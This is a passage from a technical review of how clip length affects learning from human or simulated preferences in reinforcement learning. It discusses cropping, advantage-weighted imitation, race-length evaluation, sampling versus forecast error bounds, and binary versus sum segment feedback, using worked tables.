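| Christiano and colleagues | Eight MuJoCo tasks | 1; 15 to 60 | 700 | Oracle | 5 | Much better |
| Lee and colleagues | Quadruped, walking | 1; longer | – | Scripted, from the true reward | 10 | Better |
| *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* | Reward learning from synthetic data | 1 to 20 | Seven dataset sizes | Noise-free, from partial returns | – | Better |
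| *LEMUR* | Control with several objectives | 1; 35; 50 | 300 per teacher | Teachers with different priorities | – | Better, but short segments held up |
| *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* | Walker tasks | 25; 200 | – | – | – | About the same in most cases |

The 2026 results don't contradict the earlier ones. At least in simulated movement tasks, a label on a clip of a few dozen steps seems to be more useful than a label on a single step, but the Walker results suggest that lengthening clips can stop helping by 25 steps. None of these experiments shows when it stops helping for a robot-arm task with several stages, where a 25-step clip may show only one stage.

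Longer segments can improve results per label without improving them per step viewed. In the experiment with *LEMUR*, 300 queries cover 600 steps when the segments are single steps, 21,000 when they have 35 steps and 30,000 when they have 50. The 50-step segments would therefore be more efficient per step viewed only if agents needed over 15,000 single-step labels to do as well. On the Walker tasks, if labels on 25-step and 200-step segments work equally well, the shorter segments achieve the same result with an eighth of the footage.

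Some researchers therefore fix the total number of steps viewed, as *SP3O* (2026) does in its analysis, so that doubling the clip length halves the number of pairs.

### Cropping a clip after the rater has seen it

A system could show raters a clip long enough for a sound judgement and then train the reward model on only part of it.

*SURF* (2022) crops labelled pairs to get more training examples from each label without taking more of the rater's time. It takes a shorter run of steps from each segment in a pair and trains the reward model on the shortened pair with the original label. The reasoning is that a person would probably still prefer the same clip if both were slightly shifted or resized.

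Cropping a pair of clips can make their label wrong even if it was perfect for the full clips. If the reward differences are independent from step to step with mean zero, the full sum over *L* steps and the sum over a crop of *k* steps have correlation √(*k*/*L*). The probability that the two sums have opposite signs, which makes the label wrong for the crop, is arccos(√(*k*/*L*))/π. The table gives this error rate for crops of a 50-step segment, both under this assumption and when a tenth of the variance comes from a constant difference between the clips.

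| Steps kept out of 50 | Wrong labels, independent differences | Wrong labels, partly constant differences |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10% | 4% |
| 40 | 15% | 6% |
| 25 | 25% | 12% |

Most of these errors fall on pairs with similar returns, where a wrong label distorts the reward model least. Light cropping should therefore do little harm when one behaviour is better throughout, but it is riskier when a single event decided the comparison. For example, an oracle might prefer one robot to another that walks better but falls near the end of its clip. Cropping out the fall would then train the reward model to give good walking a low reward.

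### Learning from long segments, acting on short ones

Most algorithms train the reward model on whole segments and then use it one step at a time. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch wastes much of the information in the labels. The loss constrains only the sum of predicted rewards over a segment. If that sum is 5, a model that gives 1 to each of five steps fits the label as well as one that gives 5 to the first step and 0 to the rest. The agent would learn very different behaviour from the two models.

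Instead of rewards, PAWS learns advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the alternatives. It starts from recorded segments and works in three stages:

1. It trains an advantage model on the preferences, using the Bradley-Terry loss with advantages in place of rewards.
2. It adds up the predicted advantages over each segment, to get a total *A*, and gives the segment a weight proportional to exp(*A*/λ).
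3. It trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, counting every action in a segment by that segment's weight.

The constant λ controls how selective the imitation is. PAWS chooses λ so that the weights are about as concentrated as if a given share of the segments had full weight and the rest had none. This share is 10% on the robot-arm tasks.

Taranovic and colleagues tested PAWS on ten Meta-world tasks, using recordings from four policies ranging from poor to expert. A simulated teacher labelled the pairs according to how likely the best policy was to take the recorded actions, so the labels reflect the quality of decisions, not partial return. With 500 labels, PAWS succeeded 78% of the time on average. When the policy update used the predicted advantages of single steps instead, success was 63% or 67%, depending on the type of network. Plain imitation of all the recordings reached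 57%.

They then trained one advantage model on 500 preferences over 64-step segments and used it to update the policy on shorter and shorter segments. Each result is an average over the ten tasks and five runs, except the 64-step result, which is taken from the main experiment and averages ten runs.

| Steps per segment in the policy update | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 | 78.2% |
| 32 | 75.8% |
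| 16 | 69.9% |
| 8 | 64.3% |

Success fell each time the segments were shortened, although the labels never changed. The first halving reduced success only slightly, and most of the drop came between 32 and 8 steps. At 8 steps, success was almost as low as the 63% that the same type of network achieved with single steps.

Besides the mismatch between training and use, longer segments may also work better because errors average out over them. If each predicted advantage has an independent error, adding up 64 of them makes a steady difference in quality 64 times as large but the typical error only 8 times as large. Longer segments would then work better even if the model had trained on single steps. Each recording comes from one policy, so good actions tend to appear alongside other good actions, which makes this effect more likely. Taranovic and colleagues say that single-step weights would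 probably do better if quality varied from one action to the next, and that PAWS is less suited to segments that mix good and bad actions because it gives every action in a segment the same weight.

A further experiment also varied the length of the labelled segments. It used 10,000 preference pairs for 64-step segments, 20,000 for 32-step segments, and so on, to keep the total number of labelled steps roughly the same. With single-step updates, success fell sharply as segments grew from 1 step to about 16, and stayed low for longer segments. Success was much more stable with updates on whole segments.

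The number of labels fell as the segments got longer, which could explain some of the decline. It can't easily explain the gap between the two kinds of update, because both had the same reduction in labels. The gap is some of the clearest evidence that longer clips make it harder to assign credit to individual steps. It also suggests that the best clip length depends on the algorithm. Long clips hurt an algorithm that needs an accurate reward for every step more than one that only ranks segments.

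In a smaller test with human labels, ten people who were not authors of the paper each compared 50 pairs on two tasks, Button Press and Door Open. PAWS again had the highest average success on both, though its lead on Button Press was small. This suggests PAWS also works with human raters, but the test did not vary clip length.

### Preferences over whole races

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, collected far longer clips from the driving game Gran Turismo 7. Their 79 race recordings lasted between 2,040 and 12,407 steps. Experts watched the recordings and ranked small groups of them from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 pairwise preferences.

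The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how well a reward function agrees with such preferences. If *P* is the number of pairs on which the two agree and *Q* the number on which they disagree, and there are no ties, the coefficient is

$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. The paper's best reward functions for aggressive driving scored 0.77, which corresponds to agreement on about 88% of pairs.

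Muslimani and colleagues tested how much of a race is needed to calculate the score. They kept the experts' preferences over full races but calculated the returns from extracts of 50 to 1,000 steps, using several reward functions with randomly chosen weights for overtaking and collisions. Extracts of at least 500 steps gave scores similar to those from full races, while shorter extracts gave less similar scores. Five hundred steps is about a quarter of the shortest race and 4% of the longest.

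Short extracts probably miss the events that matter. In a separate evaluation, agents trained to drive aggressively averaged about 24 collisions and four overtaking attempts per race, so a 50-step extract would often contain neither. Rewards are rare in this task too, and even a few hundred steps may be too few to capture them.

The test shows only that 500 steps are enough to evaluate a finished reward function. They may not be enough to train one, because training also requires working out which steps deserve the credit. No one asked the experts to judge 500-step clips, so it isn't known whether they would have given the same answers.

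Another experiment from the same paper did train reward functions on long recordings, and it shows how the scale of the reward can matter. A program made the 1,429 labels by preferring the faster lap in each pair, so they contained no human error. The reward function had only one weight to learn, for progress along the track. Training with the standard cross-entropy loss gave a weight of about 0.5. Muslimani and colleagues also trained with their own loss, under which a pair stops affecting the weight when the prediction is confidently wrong, and got weights of about 7 on average. Both versions agreed with the labels on about 98% of pairs.

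They attribute the low weight to the few pairs that the reward function got wrong. Under the standard loss, the push *P* − μ(1) stays near its maximum size when a prediction is confident and wrong, and shrinks towards zero when it is confident and right. A few pairs that a simple reward function can't fit can therefore cancel the pushes from all the others. Longer clips could make this worse, since their larger sums produce confident predictions sooner.

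The two reward functions ranked laps almost identically, but the agents trained on them drove differently because the learned weight was only one part of the reward, and the other parts stayed fixed. The average lap took 277.7 seconds with the standard loss, slightly slower than with the game's default reward, and 270.7 seconds with the alternative loss.

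## The best clip length for a fixed amount of viewing

For a fixed amount of viewing, longer clips mean fewer labels. If a rater watches 10,000 steps of video and each query compares two clips, 10-step clips allow 500 queries and 50-step clips allow 100.

Most of the work on this question is theoretical. *SP3O* derives a formula for the error at each clip length and tests its main prediction on one simulated robot. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) shows that the benefit of cutting footage into more pieces depends on the kind of answer the rater gives about each piece.

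### A rater who looks past the end of the clip

SP3O trains the agent directly on preferences, without a reward model. It makes the actions in the better clip more likely and those in the worse clip less likely, in proportion to the difference between the clips. A single answer doesn't show how large that difference is, so SP3O collects several answers about the same pair and infers the difference from the share of votes.

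Its preference model assumes that raters also consider what will probably happen after the clip. The value of a clip is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r(s_k, a_k) + \gamma^{L-1} \hat Q(s_L, a_L)$$

where $\hat Q$ is the rater's estimate of all the reward from the last step onwards if the agent carries on as it does now. The probability of preferring one clip depends on the difference between the two values, through the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. (The discount factor γ gives less weight to *later* rewards here, whereas in the Myopic teacher it gives less weight to earlier ones.)

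Two clips may show a robot at the same average distance from its goal, but approaching it in one and moving away in the other. Their partial returns may be equal, but most people would prefer the clip where the robot approaches, and $\hat Q$ captures that preference. The rater's forecast can be wrong by up to ν in either direction. Unlike a rater who judges by regret, this rater only has to predict what the current agent will do, not what an optimal agent would do.

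### Sampling error and forecast error

Suppose the system can show the rater *N* steps between updates of the policy, enough for *N*/2*L* pairs. The researchers ask how accurately *N*/2*L* clips, drawn independently, reveal the average value of the policy's clips. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\,\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

with probability at least 1 − δ.

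The square-root term is the sampling error. Because a clip's value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the sample average can be from the true average. Doubling *L* halves the number of clips and multiplies this term by √2.

The remaining error comes from the rater's forecast. The rater guesses the rewards from the end of the clip onward, so discounting multiplies any mistake in that guess by γ for each step before the last. The researchers allow these mistakes to all be in the same direction, so adding more clips doesn't average them out and only longer clips reduce them.

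The table shows the results for γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ν = 2. Clip values then lie between 0 and 10, so the rater's forecast can be off by a fifth of the range.

| Clip length | Forecast error | Sampling error, *N* = 10,000 | Total | Sampling error, *N* = 100,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.19 | 2.19 | 0.06 | 2.06 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 0.43 | 1.74 | 0.14 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.38 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
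| 23 | 0.20 | 0.92 | **1.12** | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 36 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 0.36 | **0.41** |
| 50 | 0.01 | 1.36 | 1.37 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The total is lowest with clips of 23 steps for the smaller budget of 10,000 steps, and with clips of 36 steps for the larger one. The exact length matters little. With the smaller budget, any length from 18 to 30 steps keeps the total within 3% of the minimum.

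The best clip length increases with the budget because a larger budget reduces only the sampling error. At the best length, one more step adds as much sampling error as it removes forecast error. Ten times the budget divides the sampling error by √10, or about 3.2, at every length, but doesn't change the forecast error. Longer clips are then worthwhile until these two changes balance again. Since the forecast error falls by 10% with each step, a tenfold increase in budget adds only about 13 steps to the best length.

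Raters who forecast badly also need longer clips. With 10,000 steps, the best length is 15 for ν = 1, 23 for ν = 2 and 31 for ν = 4. Under the formula, single steps are always best if the rater forecasts perfectly. They are also best when the budget is very small, as with ν = 2 and *N* = 1,000, because longer clips would leave too few labels.

The formula is more useful for showing the direction of these effects than for choosing a clip length. It gives an upper limit on the error, and the length that minimises this limit may not minimise the error itself. It is also very sensitive to γ. With γ = 0.99, a forecast error of a fifth of the range and a budget of 90,000 steps, it gives a best length of about 220 steps.

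### The test on HalfCheetah

The researchers tested the prediction on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, in episodes of 1,000 steps. They trained agents with clips of 5 to 40 steps, in increments of 5, at six budgets from one sixteenth to twice that of their main experiment. Each combination had 4,000 runs, for a total of 192,000. The best clip length rose with the budget, as the formula predicts.

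Few experiments in this field have nearly as many runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers probably needed that many because the differences between clip lengths were small compared with the variation between runs. They report the scores only in charts, which show each score relative to the average for runs with the same random seed.

In the main experiment, the agent recorded ten episodes before each update, and the methods that compare whole episodes used all 45 possible pairs, for a viewing budget of 90,000 steps per update. SP3O got enough clip pairs to match that budget. The ten episodes contain only 10,000 different steps, so each step appeared in about nine queries. The clips were therefore not independent, although the formula assumes they are.

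The way the researchers simulated the teacher raises a bigger doubt about their explanation. For $\hat Q$, the teacher used the rewards that the agent actually collected after the clip, so it had no forecast error that longer clips could reduce. Adding those rewards to the ones inside the clip gives the discounted return from the clip's first step onwards, wherever the clip ends. For any given pair of starting points, the teacher would therefore give the same verdict whether the clips lasted 5 steps or 40, apart from random variation in the votes.

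Something else must then have made longer clips worthwhile at large budgets. One possible cause is that SP3O makes several passes over each batch of labels, and the policy changes during those passes. The algorithm corrects for that change within the clip, but still uses the old policy's rewards for what happens after the clip ends. The resulting error shrinks with longer clips but not with more labels, so it would produce the same pattern. The researchers didn't test this explanation separately.

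### Clips against whole episodes

The main experiment compared SP3O, using clips of 5, 20 and 50 steps, with Online DPO, P3O and ZPG, which learn from whole episodes. The researchers trained every agent for 100 updates, varied the length of the episodes, and averaged 100 runs for each result. All the methods got the same amount of footage except ZPG, which had 25 episode pairs per update instead of 45. The table shows how the average reward per step changed as episodes got longer.

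| Task | SP3O | Online DPO | P3O | ZPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Rose | Rose | Stayed flat | Fell |
| HalfCheetah | Stayed flat | Fell | Stayed flat | Fell |
| Swimmer | Rose | Fell | Fell | Fell |

With the longest episodes, SP3O beat all the other algorithms on every task at one or more of its three clip lengths. The comparison favors SP3O, because it counts the best of three lengths on each task, and someone training a robot would have to choose the length beforehand. The algorithms also differ in more than the footage they use, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of cutting episodes into clips.

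SP3O's teacher also used information that the viewing budget doesn't count, because the clip values it relied on included rewards from steps after the clip. With γ at 0.99, as it was for Ant and HalfCheetah, those later steps carry 95% of the weight in a 5-step clip's value and 61% in a 50-step clip's, assuming that rewards are steady and the episode still has a long way to run. A person who watched only 5 steps would have to guess at the rest, and nobody has measured how well people do that.

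In a second experiment, the teacher had no such knowledge and scored only the text it compared. The researchers trained a language model, GPT-J, to write less toxic text, using a program that scored toxicity in place of a rater. SP3O compared single sentences, while Online DPO and P3O compared whole passages, but all three compared a similar amount of text in total. As the researchers lengthened the passages from 64 to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), SP3O became faster at reducing toxicity and the other two became slower. Each result averages only five runs, and a sentence of text is only loosely comparable to a clip.

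### From simulated votes to rater minutes

None of these experiments used human raters, and few laboratories could afford to repeat them with people. The simulated teacher judged each pair 50 times. At the main budget, 20-step clips make 2,250 pairs per update, which require 112,500 answers. Training one agent takes 100 updates, or more than 11 million answers, and at 4 seconds per answer that is about 12,500 hours. Each pair also counts only once toward the budget of 90,000 steps, although 50 separate answers from people would require 50 viewings.

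With repeated votes on the same pair, SP3O can estimate how much better one clip is from the share of answers that favour it, such as 75%. This works less well when one clip is obviously better. If each answer is right 99% of the time, all 50 votes agree in about 61% of cases, and SP3O can then tell only that the difference is large.

Measuring the budget in steps instead of minutes favours short clips, because it leaves out the time people spend on every query regardless of clip length. If this fixed time equals 60 steps of viewing per query and comes out of the same budget of 10,000 steps, the best length in the worked example rises from 23 steps to 28.

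The formula also assumes that the rater judges everything inside the clip perfectly, however long it is. Suppose instead that misjudgements of the footage add 0.01, an invented figure, to the error for every step in the clip. The best length then falls from 23 steps to 19 for the smaller budget and from 36 to 25 for the larger one, and no budget, however large, would justify clips longer than 30 steps. Whether raters with plenty of time should watch longer clips therefore depends on how their errors in judging the footage grow with clip length, which no experiment has established.

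### Thumbs up or a total

Du and colleagues study a simpler kind of feedback, in which a rater sees every step of an episode and answers once about each segment. They divide an episode of *H* steps into *m* segments of equal length, so the footage per episode never changes and only the number of answers does. They consider two kinds of answer:

- Binary feedback is a thumbs up or thumbs down. The probability of a thumbs up is 1/(1 + e^−*x*), where *x* is the sum of the rewards in the segment.
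- Sum feedback is the sum itself, plus random noise from every step.

They measure learning by cumulative regret, the total reward that the agent loses during training because it doesn't follow the best policy from the start. (This regret belongs to a whole training run, whereas the regret in preference models belongs to a clip.)

Under binary feedback, cutting episodes into more segments greatly reduces cumulative regret. Du and colleagues prove an upper bound on their algorithm's regret that contains the factor exp(*H* *r*_max/(2*m*)), where *H* is the number of steps in an episode, *m* is the number of segments, and *r*_max is the largest possible reward per step. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of almost this size in the hardest cases.

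Longer clips can make ratings less informative because the sigmoid flattens at its ends. Suppose one segment earns 0.4 per step and another earns 0.1. Over 5 steps, their sums are 2 and 0.5, and they get a thumbs up 88% and 62% of the time, so a moderate number of ratings will show which is better. Over 100 steps, the sums are 40 and 10, and both get a thumbs up more than 99.99% of the time, so the ratings give almost no information about which is better.

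*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* extends the theory to tasks with too many states to list. It also tightens the lower limit, which is now proportional to √*m* · exp(*H* *r*_max/2*m*) for a given number of episodes. The table gives both factors for 100-step episodes with *r*_max = 0.5, the values used in Du and colleagues' experiments.

| Segments per episode | Steps per segment | exp(*H* *r*_max/2*m*) | Multiplied by √*m* |
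|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 72 billion | 72 billion |
| 5 | 20 | 148 | 332 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.2 | 38.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 15.6 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.3 | 12.8 |

Shortening segments to 5 steps gives almost all of the improvement. Below that, the lower limit hardly changes, and it is slightly worse for single steps than for pairs. A particular algorithm may not follow the lower limit, but the limit gives little reason to shorten segments further once the sums in a segment are small.

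In simulations with nine states and five actions, Du and colleagues found that cumulative regret, averaged over 20 runs of 30,000 episodes each, rose very steeply as they reduced the number of segments from 20 to one. The theory leads to the same conclusion whether the agent knows in advance how its actions change the state or has to learn this.

Sum feedback gave a very different result, which surprised the researchers. The number of segments affects the bound on cumulative regret only by a logarithmic factor. In a smaller simulation, regret stayed almost the same with few segments and fell slightly with many.

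When raters report totals, cutting an episode into shorter clips leaves the episode's total just as uncertain. Suppose each step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The total for a 100-step episode then has noise of √100 = 10. If the rater instead reports ten totals of 10 steps each, each total has noise of √10, or about 3.2, and their sum again has noise of 10. This sum matters because the agent needs to find the policy with the highest total over an episode. A thumbs up, by contrast, discards the size of the total, and it discards more information the longer the clip is.

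The formula from *SP3O* treats each clip's value as a number that the rater reports with some forecast error. It therefore leaves out the loss from turning that number into a choice, which dominates Du and colleagues' binary result. In practice, SP3O needs its 50 votes per pair to recover some of the information about size that a single choice loses.

### Unequal pieces

Raters might find it more natural to judge a reach, a grasp and a lift separately than to judge equal stretches of time. But equal segments worked best in the simulations from the 2026 extension, and its theory suggests why. Under binary feedback, each segment contributes a cost of

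$$e^{x} + e^{-x} + 2, \qquad x = \ell\, r_{\max}$$

where ℓ is its length in steps. This cost rises ever more steeply, so a long segment loses more than a short one gains. With *r*_max = 0.5, two 10-step segments cost about 301 together, while one of 5 steps and one of 15 cost about 1,824.

That result applies to one type of algorithm and one method of proof, and the researchers leave open whether another algorithm could benefit from clips of unequal length. Their model also doesn't account for the possibility that raters find a complete event easier to judge than half of one.

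### The same budget spent on comparisons

A choice between two clips depends on the difference between their total rewards, whereas a thumbs up depends on the total for a single clip. Long clips therefore cause the same loss in comparisons only when the two behaviours differ a lot. If both clips have a total reward of about 40, the answer still depends on small differences. Systems that select close pairs avoid part of the problem, but people also make the most mistakes on those pairs.

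Consider the Stoc teacher from B-Pref, which chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, and suppose that one behaviour is better by a steady 0.1 per step. The reward model has to estimate that advantage from 10,000 steps of viewing. If *P* is the probability that the teacher picks the better clip, the *N*/2*L* labels give an estimate with a typical error of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tfrac{NL}{2}\,P(1-P)}}$$

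This approximation holds when there are enough labels of both kinds.

| Clip length | Labels | Teacher picks the better clip | Expected wrong labels | Typical error in the estimate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 52% | 2,375 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 62% | 378 | 0.013 |
| 15 | 333 | 82% | 61 | 0.009 |
| 25 | 200 | 92% | 15 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 100 | 99% | 0.7 | – |

The estimate of the advantage is best with clips of about 15 steps, where nearly one label in five is wrong. The wrong labels help because their frequency shows how large the advantage is. With 50-step clips, there is about a 50% chance that all 100 labels favour the better behaviour, in which case the reward model learns only that the advantage is large. So the clip length that maximises rater accuracy does not give the best estimate. Longer clips would do much less harm if the algorithm only had to rank the two behaviours.

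The best clip length is roughly 1.5 divided by the advantage per step, so it is longer when the advantage is smaller. For an advantage of 0.03, it would be about 50 steps. The best length for this teacher would rise as the agent improves and the remaining differences between its clips shrink.

The best clip length is different for an oracle, because an oracle never makes the errors that reveal how much two clips differ. If all features of the behaviour persist equally from step to step, an oracle's label is equally informative at any clip length. Viewing 10,000 steps then gives 5,000 labels with single-step clips but only 100 with 50-step clips, so the shortest clips are much better. They lose this advantage when rewards are so rare that most pairs of single steps tie.
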